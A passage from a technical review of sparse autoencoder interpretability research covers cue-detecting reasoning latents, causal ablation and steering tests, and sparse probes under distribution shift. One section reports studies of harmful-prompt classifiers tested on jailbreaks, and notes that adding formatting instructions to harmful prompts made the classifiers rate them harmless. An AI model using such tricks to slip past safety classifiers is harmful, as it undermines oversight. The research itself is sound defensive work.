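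The selection rules exclude the backtracking latent because its ROC-AUC is 0.55, and Ma and colleagues required at least 0.6. A latent's ROC-AUC is the probability that a random reasoning text activates it more than a random ordinary text, with ties counted as half. A latent that is never active in ordinary texts would therefore have to be active in at least a fifth of the reasoning texts to qualify. For one layer of Gemma-3-4B, they also tried ranking latents by ROC-AUC or by the ratio of activation frequencies instead of Cohen's d, but the same requirement applied.

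Cutting the texts to 64 tokens probably adds to the bias. A writer restates the question and announces a plan at the beginning of a reasoning text, and tends to backtrack and combine earlier results later. Many of the published examples are announcements of a plan.

The chosen latents also changed with the data. In each of the six Gemma 3 layers tested, between 11 and 32 of the top 100 latents for the mathematics problems were also in the top 100 for the general questions. We would expect more overlap if the selection had found latents for general reasoning. The overlap may be low because the two datasets are phrased differently or because they require different kinds of reasoning.

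None of this shows how much sparsity contributes. The experiments do not vary λ on a fixed set of activations or apply the same selection to a representation that isn't sparse. In the model behind the theorem, the difference between the average reasoning activation and the average ordinary one could point mainly along the cue even without a dictionary.

### How strict the test was

Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature as one that is active on reasoning, inactive on other texts with similar wording, and stable when a paraphrase changes the wording but not the logic. They report no positive control, such as running the same search for counterexamples on a latent for a city or a programming language, so it is hard to tell whether reasoning latents are unusually poor or whether almost any latent would fail to meet this definition.

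The search also tested whether failures existed, not how often they occurred. Each round tried five candidates of each kind, for up to ten rounds, so a latent could handle most of the difficult cases correctly and still produce three errors of each kind. In practice the errors were easy to find, with a median of two rounds among the 153 latents for which Ma and colleagues report the number.

Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One text counted as non-reasoning describes somebody working out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for the pre-drilled holes, which is arguably practical reasoning. Another text, a supposed paraphrase of a reasoning text, states that ethical risks in AI development are greatest when developers collect data. In the original, a person plans how to answer a question about such risks. The paraphrase keeps a conclusion on the same subject but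 drops the planning, so a latent for planning would correctly stay inactive.

The broader limitation is that the tests examine latents one at a time. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a latent might respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning, or that information about reasoning might be spread over many latents. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein instead transferred a small group of latent activations from a run in which a model reasoned step by step to one in which it did not, which raised the log probability of the answer. Tests of single latents can't rule out that such a group carries something more than phrasing.

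### Steering with cue latents

Ma and colleagues also tried *steering* Gemma-3-12B with three latents. Steering means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model generates text, here at twice the latent's maximum activation. The model solved eight of 30 problems from a mathematics competition without steering, and six, three and eight with the three latents respectively. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%.

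They describe these results as minimal changes or declines, but the first latent reduced the model's correct answers on GPQA by nearly two thirds, so it clearly affected the output. It is unclear whether it affected reasoning in particular, because adding any direction at that strength might disrupt the model, and they report no comparison with random directions.

Other researchers have improved performance by steering. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) amplified latents they had identified as reasoning features, which raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the written reasoning 20.5% longer. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first selected latents that made keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely, then ranked them by how well they controlled the model's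 strategy. Steering with the best ones redirected models from wrong solutions to correct ones and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

These gains are consistent with the finding that the latents detect cues. Ma and colleagues suggest that amplifying a latent for "wait" makes the model more likely to write "wait", and that a model trained on reasoning texts may then go back and check its work. Such a latent would be mediating because altering it changes the output, even though it represents the word rather than the checking that follows. A compact cue can therefore be the easiest feature for a dictionary to keep and still be useful to change.

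### If reasoning is not a single atom

A defender of the atomic view can reply that reasoning is unlikely to be a single atom. Checking a sum, planning a route and drawing a general rule from examples may have little in common inside a network. On this view, each reasoning text activates a few atoms from a large family, so no single latent should be active for all reasoning texts. The theorem would then not apply, because it assumes the behaviour is spread over all the directions at once.

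This reply is reasonable, but it could be used to excuse any failed search unless it comes with a prediction of what a better search would find. If the atoms are narrower steps, dictionaries should contain latents that track those steps when the wording changes. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such latents by searching one language model's dictionaries for matches to five reasoning relations, including planning, backtracking and induction. They then rewrote passages to remove a relation's typical words but keep the relation, or to keep the words but remove the relation.

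All the dictionaries had 65,536 latents, with an average of 128 active per input. Two took the activation at a single token as input, and others took the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. The best backtracking latents of the two token-level dictionaries recognised fewer than 5% of the backtracking passages that lacked the typical words. The corresponding latent of a dictionary trained to reconstruct passage averages recognised 66%.

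The token-level result suggests that using narrower concepts would not be enough to solve the problem. Sparsity alone does not seem to be the cause either, because with the same number of active latents per input, the passage-level dictionary still found a latent that mostly survived the loss of the cue. This is probably because averaging weakens brief signals relative to persistent ones. A word that occurs once in 128 tokens contributes 1/128 of its strength to the average, while something present throughout the passage keeps all of it. In the theorem's terms, averaging makes *a* small and preserves more of the persistent part of the behaviour.

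The improvement is limited. Wang and colleagues' score combines the share of passages a latent recognises when the typical words are absent with the share of misleading passages it correctly rejects. A latent that is never active would score 50%. The two token-level dictionaries scored 46.6% and 25.9%. A dictionary trained both to reconstruct a passage and to predict a neighbouring one scored between 59% and 64% in three settings, which is still far from reliable.

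Cues are also a problem outside research on reasoning. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for latents that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two Gemma 3 models. They checked how strongly each latent depended on the letter of the correct option, the prompt template, the order of the options, and surface properties of the text such as length and topic. A latent failed if it ranked in the top fifth for dependence on any of the four. When they adapted an existing method for finding latents linked to hallucination, 95.5% of the latents it relied on failed. The test is strict, since 59% of all latents would fail in a single setting if the four rankings were unrelated. The higher failure rate still suggests that a method which selects latents for predicting errors tends to pick up the format of the question too.

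## Whether learned features have causal effects inside the model

Amplifying a latent that only detects the word "wait" can still change how a language model reasons. Another latent can have a convincing description, or point in exactly the right direction, and have no effect on the output. To find out whether a latent mediates the model's output, researchers have to change it and run the rest of the network.

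### Measuring the effect of a latent

Ablating latent j subtracts zⱼdⱼ from the activation, where zⱼ is the latent's entry in the code and dⱼ is its direction. Dictionaries reconstruct activations imperfectly, so if the researcher replaces the activation with an edited reconstruction, the output changes partly because of the edit and partly because of the reconstruction error. To isolate the effect of the edit, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one for single latents, and add the original error back after the edit for groups of latents.

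Steering adds a multiple of dⱼ instead, and needs a comparison with a random direction of the same length to rule out general disruption. It should also be compared with steering by the *difference of means*, which is the average activation on inputs that have some property minus the average on inputs that lack it, and requires no dictionary. If latents are the units the network works with, steering with them should work at least as well as steering with the difference of means.

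A close match between a latent's direction and a known feature can't replace these tests, because it involves only the decoder. The encoder determines when the latent is active, and later layers determine how that affects the output. A readable description can't replace the tests either, because it summarises the inputs that activate the latent, not the latent's effect on the output.

### Latents that match an atom but never activate

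*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, examines how often a latent that closely matches a feature's direction has no causal effect. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 artificial features into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations, found the latent closest in direction to each of the 22 features, and ablated it while only that feature was present.

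In a deliberately degraded dictionary, 17 of the 22 closest latents (77%) were never active when their atom was present, so ablating them had no effect. In a well-trained dictionary, this was true of two of the 22 (9%). The abstract presents the 77% as a share of features that pass a standard similarity test, a cosine of at least 0.90, but the detailed results show that only one of the 17 passed. There is little reason to expect a latent to respond to an atom it doesn't resemble, so the other 16 are not evidence about good matches.

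Bal later repeated the experiment with stricter controls on the computation. In the degraded dictionary, 18 matches passed the test, and three of those latents were never active. In the well-trained dictionary, all 22 passed, and again two were never active. The degraded dictionary matched about 11% of the atoms in the original experiment and 82% in the repeat, so its results depend heavily on the training run.

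All five failures in the repeat had the same cause. The network had stored some atoms in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which the restricted isometry condition rules out, and the dictionary had learned one latent for each pair. Because codes can't be negative, that latent was active for one atom and never for the other. It counted as a match for both only because Bal, following common practice, ignored the sign of the cosine. Requiring a positive cosine would have excluded all five cases. The audit therefore shows a flaw in a common similarity measure, but gives little reason to think that many correctly matched latents are inert.

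Steering along these directions did work. When Bal forced one of the latents in the well-trained dictionary to a negative value, the output for the atom it had failed to detect rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. The encoder never produces negative values, though, so this is an effect of the direction rather than of the latent as the dictionary uses it.

Bal also tested a published dictionary for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts. Each concept's direction was the mean activation on eight prompts about it minus the mean on eight other prompts. Only seven concepts had a latent whose cosine similarity with their direction was at least 0.5, and one of the seven latents (14%) was never active on its concept. With so few cases, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 58%. Ablation was also much less specific than in the toy network. The median effect on a concept's own words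 was 1.6 times the effect on other concepts' words, compared with 134 times for the well-trained toy dictionary.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders can find readable latents even in a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained autoencoders on the activations. A language model described each latent from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge which marked words activated the latent. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and randomised versions. The scores fell to near chance when every occurrence of a word received a new random vector at the input.

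The likely explanation is that text is already sparse, since any one word is absent from most places, and a random network preserves much of this structure. The random network's latents mostly responded to one or a few words in every layer, while the trained network's latents became less tied to particular words in the later layers. So the dictionaries had captured something the trained network had learned that the usual score didn't measure. The gap in scores was wider for small models.

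A random network hasn't learned to use any of the features in its activations, so a good description of a latent can reflect patterns in the data rather than a learned computation. A latent for a spurious feature such as "she" could therefore get an excellent score in a network that has never learned anything about nurses.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the trained network and restricted the dictionary instead. In one version the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another the encoder did. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Compared with fully trained autoencoders, these baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept from a few latents, and 0.73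 against 0.72 on a test of causal editing.

Training can still change the directions in the soft-frozen version substantially. The cosine limit of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so a latent that starts perpendicular to an atom can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, one of the models tested, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Good scores for this version indicate that a dictionary doesn't need accurate directions to score well, but they don't show that it needs no training. The versions with a fully frozen decoder or encoder are a stricter test, and Korznikov and colleagues describe these as competitive too.

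The causal editing result is the most surprising because it comes from an intervention. The test, RAVEL, measures whether changing some latents can make a model place Paris in Japan, for example, without altering other facts about the city, such as its language. A separate optimisation selects which latents to change. When Hoang and colleagues ran it on three dictionaries for the same model, it selected between 2,828 and 12,900 latents for the country of a city, which is more than the activation has dimensions. With so many directions available, some combination can probably approximate almost any edit, even if the individual directions are arbitrary. A good score therefore shows that the selection works, but not that each latent has a causal role of its own.

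Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known atoms in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some atoms were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the atoms and the other three only 7% to 9%. The recovered atoms were almost all among the most common, as we would expect from the recovery principle. When all atoms were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none despite explaining about 67% of the variance.

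### Small effects and joint effects

The effect of an ablation is easiest to predict for latents that respond to a single word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, chose latents whose directions closely matched the vector for one token, and ablated them wherever they were active. They measured the change in that token's *logit*, its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. For comparison, they ablated other latents from the same dictionary with similar average activations. Ablating the single-token latents lowered the logit more in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one pairing of model and dictionary.

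These tests show a difference between groups of latents, which is a weaker result than the word "necessary" suggests. For latents that detect ordinary nouns, the token's logit dropped by 0.063 on average, which reduces its odds by about 6% if the other logits stay the same. Only 13% of these latents changed the logit by more than 0.1. The average drop was larger for numbers, at 0.52.

Part of the effect could also be automatic. If a model represents a token similarly at its input and output, subtracting the token's direction may lower its logit even if no later layer responds to the change. Cho and colleagues checked this with controls that were equally aligned with token vectors, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine tests.

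The effect depended on the latent's layer. For one set of Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, the average drop rose from 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.26 in the last. Ablations in early layers instead caused more disruption in later layers. A researcher who looks only at the final output could therefore underestimate the role of an early latent.

The effect of ablating a latent also varied with the dictionary. In two Llama-based models, 96% to 98% of the ablations left the token's rank within twice its original value, compared with 62% to 71% in two Gemma 2 models with dictionaries from a different family. Cho and colleagues attribute the higher figures to other latents compensating for the missing one. But a latent that contributed very little would give the same result, and the gap could also come from differences between the models. Their comparisons within the Gemma models are more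 informative. For 627 matched pairs, BatchTopK latents disturbed later layers more than JumpReLU latents for the same token. In a smaller test that changed only the activation function, JumpReLU latents had the larger effects, so something else about the training must also matter.

Groups of latents can have much larger effects. Hoang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B four tasks in which the prompt contains the pattern to follow, such as copying the word that came after an earlier random sequence. For each task, they selected the latents that were active in at least 90% of the examples and ablated them together. They used only examples the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Each control ablated the same number of latents, with similar activation frequency and strength.

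| Task | TopK: latents removed | TopK: accuracy after ablation | TopK: average for controls | ReLU: latents removed | ReLU: accuracy after ablation | ReLU: average for controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Finding the label for given words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| Applying made-up rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% | 78 | 71.3% | 94.4% |
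| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% | 27 | 89.9% | 98.7% |

These are better controls than random directions because they also come from the dictionary and are about as active as the latents removed. Removing nine of the 65,536 latents eliminated more than four fifths of the correct answers, which is strong evidence that the group is a mediator, though not that every latent in it is.

Even latents that contribute to a task rarely have the same effect in every context. Hoang and colleagues ablated single latents in up to 64 contexts each and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Ablating a latent always changes the activation along dⱼ, but later layers can turn that into different changes in the output. Of 239 latents selected across the four tasks and three dictionaries, only three consistently moved the logits in one direction. Inconsistent effects make sense for copying, where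 the same latent may have to support "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, but consistent directions were also rare among the latents selected for a city's country (25 of the 10,632 with enough data).

### Fifteen dictionaries against one subtraction

Steering effects can also vary between dictionaries trained the same way. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026), another single-author preprint, studied AION-1, a model trained on astronomical images and measurements. One of its inputs is a map of where survey software has detected a star or galaxy. Shifting this map by 25 pixels without changing the image reduced the model's estimate of an object's brightness by a median of 79%.

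Kendiukhov tried to repair the estimate by adding a vector to the activations halfway through the encoder. One vector was the difference between the mean activations with correct and shifted maps. Others came from 15 sparse autoencoders, using the latents that were much more active with a correct map. At equal vector length, the dictionaries restored between 26.0% and 74.7% of the lost brightness, with a median of 52.2%. A random vector restored 13.4%, so all 15 dictionaries had captured something relevant. But the difference of means restored 64.3%, and only two of the 15 dictionaries restored more. Principal components also restored more than the difference of means, at 68.1% to 73.4%.

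Three dictionaries with 2,048 latents, identical except for their random seeds, restored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. The range of 18.4 percentage points is larger than the gap between the median dictionary and the difference of means. A researcher who used one seed could have concluded either that dictionaries nearly match the difference of means or that they are far worse. The best result, 74.7%, also came from a single seed, so it may be partly due to luck.

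Reconstruction quality didn't help identify the good dictionaries. The dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error restored 53.5%, while the best one for steering had nearly three times that error, and only 10.5% of its latents were ever active.

A single direction carries much of the effect in this task, which suits the difference of means. Dictionaries might compare better on a behaviour that involves many separate features. The random control is important in either case, because in a separate test on the same model, doubling the strength of the intervention raised recovery from 46% to 89% for the difference of means and from 5% to 66% for a random vector.

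### Sparse circuits without a dictionary

When a few latents account for a behaviour, the dictionary may not be the reason so few are needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that similarly small groups of the network's own neurons, the hidden units in the blocks between its attention layers, can also account for behaviour.

Arora and colleagues used the grammar tasks from Marks and colleagues' work on sparse feature circuits. After "The parents", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones and set all the others to their average values. If the preference survives, the selected neurons are sufficient for it. In a second test, the researchers set only the selected neurons to their averages, which should remove the preference.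 About 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests, much like circuits built from SAE latents.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they tested them against the outputs of MLP blocks instead of the hidden units inside. Circuits built from the outputs needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from the hidden units. Arora and colleagues suggest that hidden units work better because the network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately, which encourages features to line up with individual units. Their method for estimating effects closed the rest of the gap between hidden units and SAEs.

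Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 neurons that influenced its answer. They selected 23 by hand that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capital of another state. For most of a set of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

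This is sparse dependence rather than sparse activity, because the output depends mainly on a few units, however many are active. On these tasks, the network's own neurons already have this property, so a small circuit of SAE latents is weak evidence that the sparsity penalty has uncovered the network's causal variables. The latents could still be easier to understand than neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their neuron circuits are too large for people to interpret easily. The tasks are also simple and highly regular, so other behaviours might need many more neurons.

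### A real effect can still be a shortcut

Hoang and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that a sparse dictionary can contain groups of mediating latents. The evidence for single latents is weaker, since their effects are often small and vary with the dictionary. Even a large and reproducible effect would not mean that a feature is invariant.

In AION-1, the feature that represents whether the detection map marks the target has a strong effect on the output but is also a shortcut. The map normally agrees with the image, so relying on it works most of the time. But Kendiukhov found that the survey software failed to mark the target in 3.68% of 5,000 images, and a model that relies on the map can then misjudge an object that is plainly visible. Because the feature does affect the output, a dictionary that isolated it perfectly would pass every ablation test.

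The same holds for gender in the biased profession classifier. Accuracy after an ablation, unlike the classifier's score, depends on the true label, but measuring it on one dataset is still not enough. If all the professors in the dataset are men and all the nurses are women, ablating the gender latent can only make a perfect classifier worse, so gender looks like a feature worth keeping. The same ablation could raise accuracy on data that also include male nurses and female professors.

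## How sparse codes perform when a correlation breaks

If a dictionary gives invariant features their own latents, a probe that uses only a few latents should lose less accuracy when a spurious correlation breaks than a probe on the raw activations, which can use every direction. Several groups have tested versions of this prediction on language models, and most of the results went against it.

### Why using few latents can help or hurt

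Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that they had expected sparse probes to do better because a dense probe can add up many faint cues that happen to match the training labels. A probe limited to a few latents can combine fewer of these cues, so it should keep only the concepts that matter most for the task.

The latents for a sparse probe are usually chosen using the training label. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compute each latent's average activation on positive and on negative examples, and keep the k latents with the largest absolute difference. A spurious feature predicts the training label, so its latent can rank as high as a valid one. In an invented example, a gender latent has activation 1 in every nurse's biography and 0 in every professor's, while a patient-care latent has activation 1 in 60% of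 the nurses' biographies and 0 elsewhere. The differences in average activation are 1 and 0.6, so a one-latent probe would use gender even though the dictionary has separated the two features perfectly.

The penalty on the probe's weights can make this worse. Kantamneni and colleagues used an L1 penalty for probes on latents and an L2 penalty, on the squared weights, for probes on raw activations. Suppose four latents each separate the training classes perfectly, with a gap between the classes of 1 for a spurious latent and 0.8 for each of three valid ones. For a given separation, the L1 penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the spurious latent, because that latent has the largest gap. The L2 penalty is smallest when the weight is spread across all four, and the three valid latents then contribute 66% of the score. If the spurious correlation reverses, the L1 probe misclassifies every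 example, while the L2 probe still classifies them correctly.

The result would reverse if the valid evidence were in one strong latent and the spurious evidence were spread over three weaker ones. So whether a sparse probe is more robust depends on whether the valid or the spurious evidence is more concentrated, and the same is true of the effect of the dictionary's sparsity penalty.

### Eight shifted datasets

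Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and trained probes on activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at the last token of each text. For eight of the tasks, they also tested the probes on 300 examples from a shifted version. Three shifted versions changed the language of the texts. Another three, for tasks about historical figures, changed how the names were written or replaced the figures with cartoon characters. The last two were harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical inference.

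The sparse probes used a ready-made dictionary with about 131,000 latents, of which 114 were active on average. Logistic regression on the raw activations usually performed better than these probes under the shift.

The sparse probes may have performed poorly because they relied on spurious latents. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks with poor results and selected the eight latents that differed most between the classes. One language model described each latent, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the ROC-AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another. The third task, identifying politicians, needed all eight latents.

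These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. In one task, the probe has to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the shifted version uses French translations of those sentences. The table shows four of the eight latents.

| What the latent responds to, according to its description | ROC-AUC in English | ROC-AUC in French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
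| Technical terms, for example from computing | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Indoor locations and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Laboratory equipment and materials | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The latent for technical terms looks spurious because it does worse than chance in French, but the most relevant latent also loses most of its accuracy. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested translations of "living room" in 15 other languages, this latent was always less active than in English, and it did not activate at all on the French translation.

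The latent fails because it detects an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. That phrase is exactly what the English task requires, so the failure has little to do with spurious correlations. A dictionary can therefore avoid a spurious cue and still fail under a shift because its latents are too narrow. Most of the eight shifts changed the language or the names, so the experiment is better evidence about narrow latents than about whether dictionaries favour causal features over spurious ones.

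A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's post about the study, objected that even an ideal dictionary might do worse than dense probes in this comparison. The experiment used one layer for every task, chosen because the raw-activation probes did best there. If the model doesn't represent the relevant concept at that layer, or the concept consists of many atoms, a dense probe can still combine many weakly related features, while a sparse one can't. Someone replied that using one layer does somewhat favour dense probes, but predicted that it would make little difference. The objection is a good reason not to use the result to judge whether the latents are real features, but the result still counts against the prediction that sparse probes are more robust in practice.

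### Using latents to find spurious cues

Latents were more useful for finding flaws in the data. In a task to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT text, one latent reached a ROC-AUC of 0.82 although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the last character of each text and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Another latent scored about 0.99 on three tasks about the topic of a news article, apparently because it responded to the length of the text.

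A robust classifier should ignore features like these, but in both cases the dictionary had a highly predictive latent for them. This confirms that sparsity doesn't filter out spurious features, though the latents do let people find and name them.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found the punctuation cue using raw activations. They ran the ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it was most active on punctuation. They note in their post that this method might miss a cue that is only the second or third most important, and that latents were considerably easier to work with because they already had descriptions.

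A grammar test gives only weak evidence that a single latent can be more robust than a dense probe. The test uses CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, one latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote much more often than the dense probe did. But the two were about equally accurate on the full test set, so the latent must have done somewhat worse on the sentences whose labels the vote confirmed. A classifier that follows the original labels less closely will automatically do better on the sentences where those labels are wrong.

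### Harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues trained probes on activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. The harmful training prompts came from the HarmBench collection and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added *jailbreaks*, wording designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules, to some of the harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The shifted test set used prompts from different collections, two jailbreaks absent from the training data, and new harmless tasks such as repeating a text in capitals.

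A linear probe on the raw activations had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single dictionary latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit that data and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted data. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap to the raw-activation probe.

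The choice of latents can't be the whole explanation, because dense probes trained on the dictionary's reconstructions of the activations also performed worse than probes on raw activations, even though they could use everything the dictionary had preserved. With the original dictionary, performance dropped by 0.0018 on ordinary test prompts and 0.048 on shifted ones. With the dictionary trained further on chat data, the drops were 0.0024 and 0.039. Both dictionaries had therefore discarded information that hardly mattered until the data changed. One possible reason is that harmful prompts of a familiar kind contain several redundant signs of harm, so losing one has little effect.

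Smith and colleagues suggest several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may represent the relevant concepts badly or miss some of them. They also came to doubt their original argument, because the dictionary might represent spurious patterns just as well as the true signal. A sparse probe would then be no more likely to rely on the true signal than on the spurious patterns.

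The sparse probes could at best have tied with the dense probe, which scored 0.999. The team had also used latents to clean the data beforehand. For example, a latent that responded to question marks showed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Removing such differences also helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have relied on them. The team still saw the results as evidence against SAEs, which, together with similar findings elsewhere, led it to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

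### Better transfer to translated prompts

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a more favourable result in 2024, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained probes on latents and on raw activations to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons, and tested the probes on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded in base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. The probe on latents had a ROC-AUC of 0.96 and the probe on raw activations 0.90. The gap was smaller on the original prompts, so the latents seem to have transferred better.

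This looks inconsistent with the "living room" latent, which did not respond to French, but the conditions were different. Bricken and colleagues trained the dictionary largely on biology texts, which improved the classifier on most of the test sets. They also used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt instead of its activation at the last token. The training texts for the dictionary and the classifier had to mark the speakers in the same way as the language model's training data.

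The baseline in this comparison may also have been too weak. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that Bricken and colleagues took the highest value of each raw activation coordinate in the same way. That makes little sense if individual coordinates have no meaning, and it worked poorly in their own tests. On 60 of their tasks, probes on latents pooled across the text beat last-token probes on raw activations 19.6% of the time. When the raw-activation probes could also learn which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7%. These tests involved no shift, so they can't account for the difference between 0.96 and 0.90, but they show how much the results of such comparisons depend on the baseline.

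Bricken and colleagues also broke a specific correlation on purpose. They noticed that the classifier treated a latent for academic formatting instructions, such as "use 2000 words and italics for headers", as evidence that a prompt was harmless. In the training data, such instructions mostly came with harmless requests. The researchers added each of three such instructions separately to 300 harmful prompts, and both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 new prompts as harmless. The latents made the weakness easy to find, but the classifier built on them was about as vulnerable as the other one.

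Among these studies, this is the most direct test of the prediction, because it changes one known spurious feature and leaves the harmful request unchanged. Having a separate latent for the cue did not protect the sparse probe here.

### New combinations of known factors

When a sparse probe fails on a language model, researchers can't tell whether the dictionary is wrong, the encoder gives the wrong code for a new input, or the probe uses the wrong latents. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these causes using artificial data with known factors.

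The smallest version has three factors, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and the label is positive if z₁ exceeds 0.5. The training data pair z₁ with z₂ and z₂ with z₃, while the test data pair z₁ with z₃. For the biographies, the training texts might combine nursing with female-associated language, or female-associated language with professorship, and the test texts would be about men who teach nursing. A classifier can use the fact that z₁ appears only with z₂ in training, but this pattern breaks in the test data.

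A linear probe can fail this test even when the label is a simple threshold on one factor. Suppose the activation has two dimensions and the directions of the three factors are 120 degrees apart, so they sum to zero. To ignore z₂, a linear probe has to measure the activation at right angles to z₂'s direction, which gives z₁ − z₃ up to scale. In the training data, z₁ and z₃ are never active together, so z₁ − z₃ exceeds 0.5 exactly when z₁ does. The probe that computes this difference is the only linear one that is perfect on the training data.

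In the test data, z₃ pushes the probe's output in the opposite direction from z₁. If both are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the probe detects only a quarter of the positive cases, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%. A linear probe in two dimensions can't depend on z₁ alone, because it would have to ignore both z₂ and z₃. The factors can still be recovered if they can't be negative and at most two are active, because each activation then has exactly one possible code, which minimising the L1 term finds.

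A linear probe can avoid interference more easily when there are more dimensions. But for a million factors with 100 active at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that linear recovery needs about 20,000 dimensions and sparse coding only about 920, ignoring constants. A typical language model's activations have a number of dimensions between the two, such as 4,096.

### What a one-pass encoder loses

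An SAE is nonlinear, so it could in principle avoid the linear probe's problem, but its encoder computes each latent with only one linear function followed by a threshold. In the example, an encoder trained on the two original pairs can compute the first latent as z₁ − z₃, set to zero when negative. This is correct on all the training data, but for a test input with z₁ = 0.8 and z₃ = 0.6, it gives 0.2 instead of 0.8. The encoder has learned to rely on which factors occur together, which can happen even if the dictionary's directions are perfect.

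*Per-input sparse coding* avoids this by searching for the best code for each activation separately. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used an algorithm called FISTA, which starts with an empty code, then repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the reconstruction error and shrinks its entries towards zero until the code settles. The result depends only on the activation and the dictionary, so it does not matter whether the combination of factors is new. The accuracy lost by replacing this search with a fixed encoder is the *amortisation gap*. A fixed encoder applies the same learned mapping to all future inputs, but it learns that mapping only from training inputs.

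Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested both approaches with 50 to 10,000 factors. When they gave FISTA the true dictionary, it classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly regardless of the number of factors, so neither the shift nor superposition makes the task impossible.

When the dictionary also had to be learned, the method alternated between computing codes with FISTA and updating the directions. With up to 500 factors, it classified 92% of the new combinations correctly, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. With more factors, it was less accurate than the linear probe. At 10,000 factors, the average correlation between its latents and the true factors was only about 0.3. Probes on the codes of ordinary SAEs showed no consistent advantage over probes on raw activations at any size.

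More training data helped only the FISTA-based method. With 100 factors, 1,000 training examples were enough to raise its correlation with the true factors from about 0.5 to 0.98. The SAEs did not catch up as the data grew.

### A better encoder can't repair a bad dictionary

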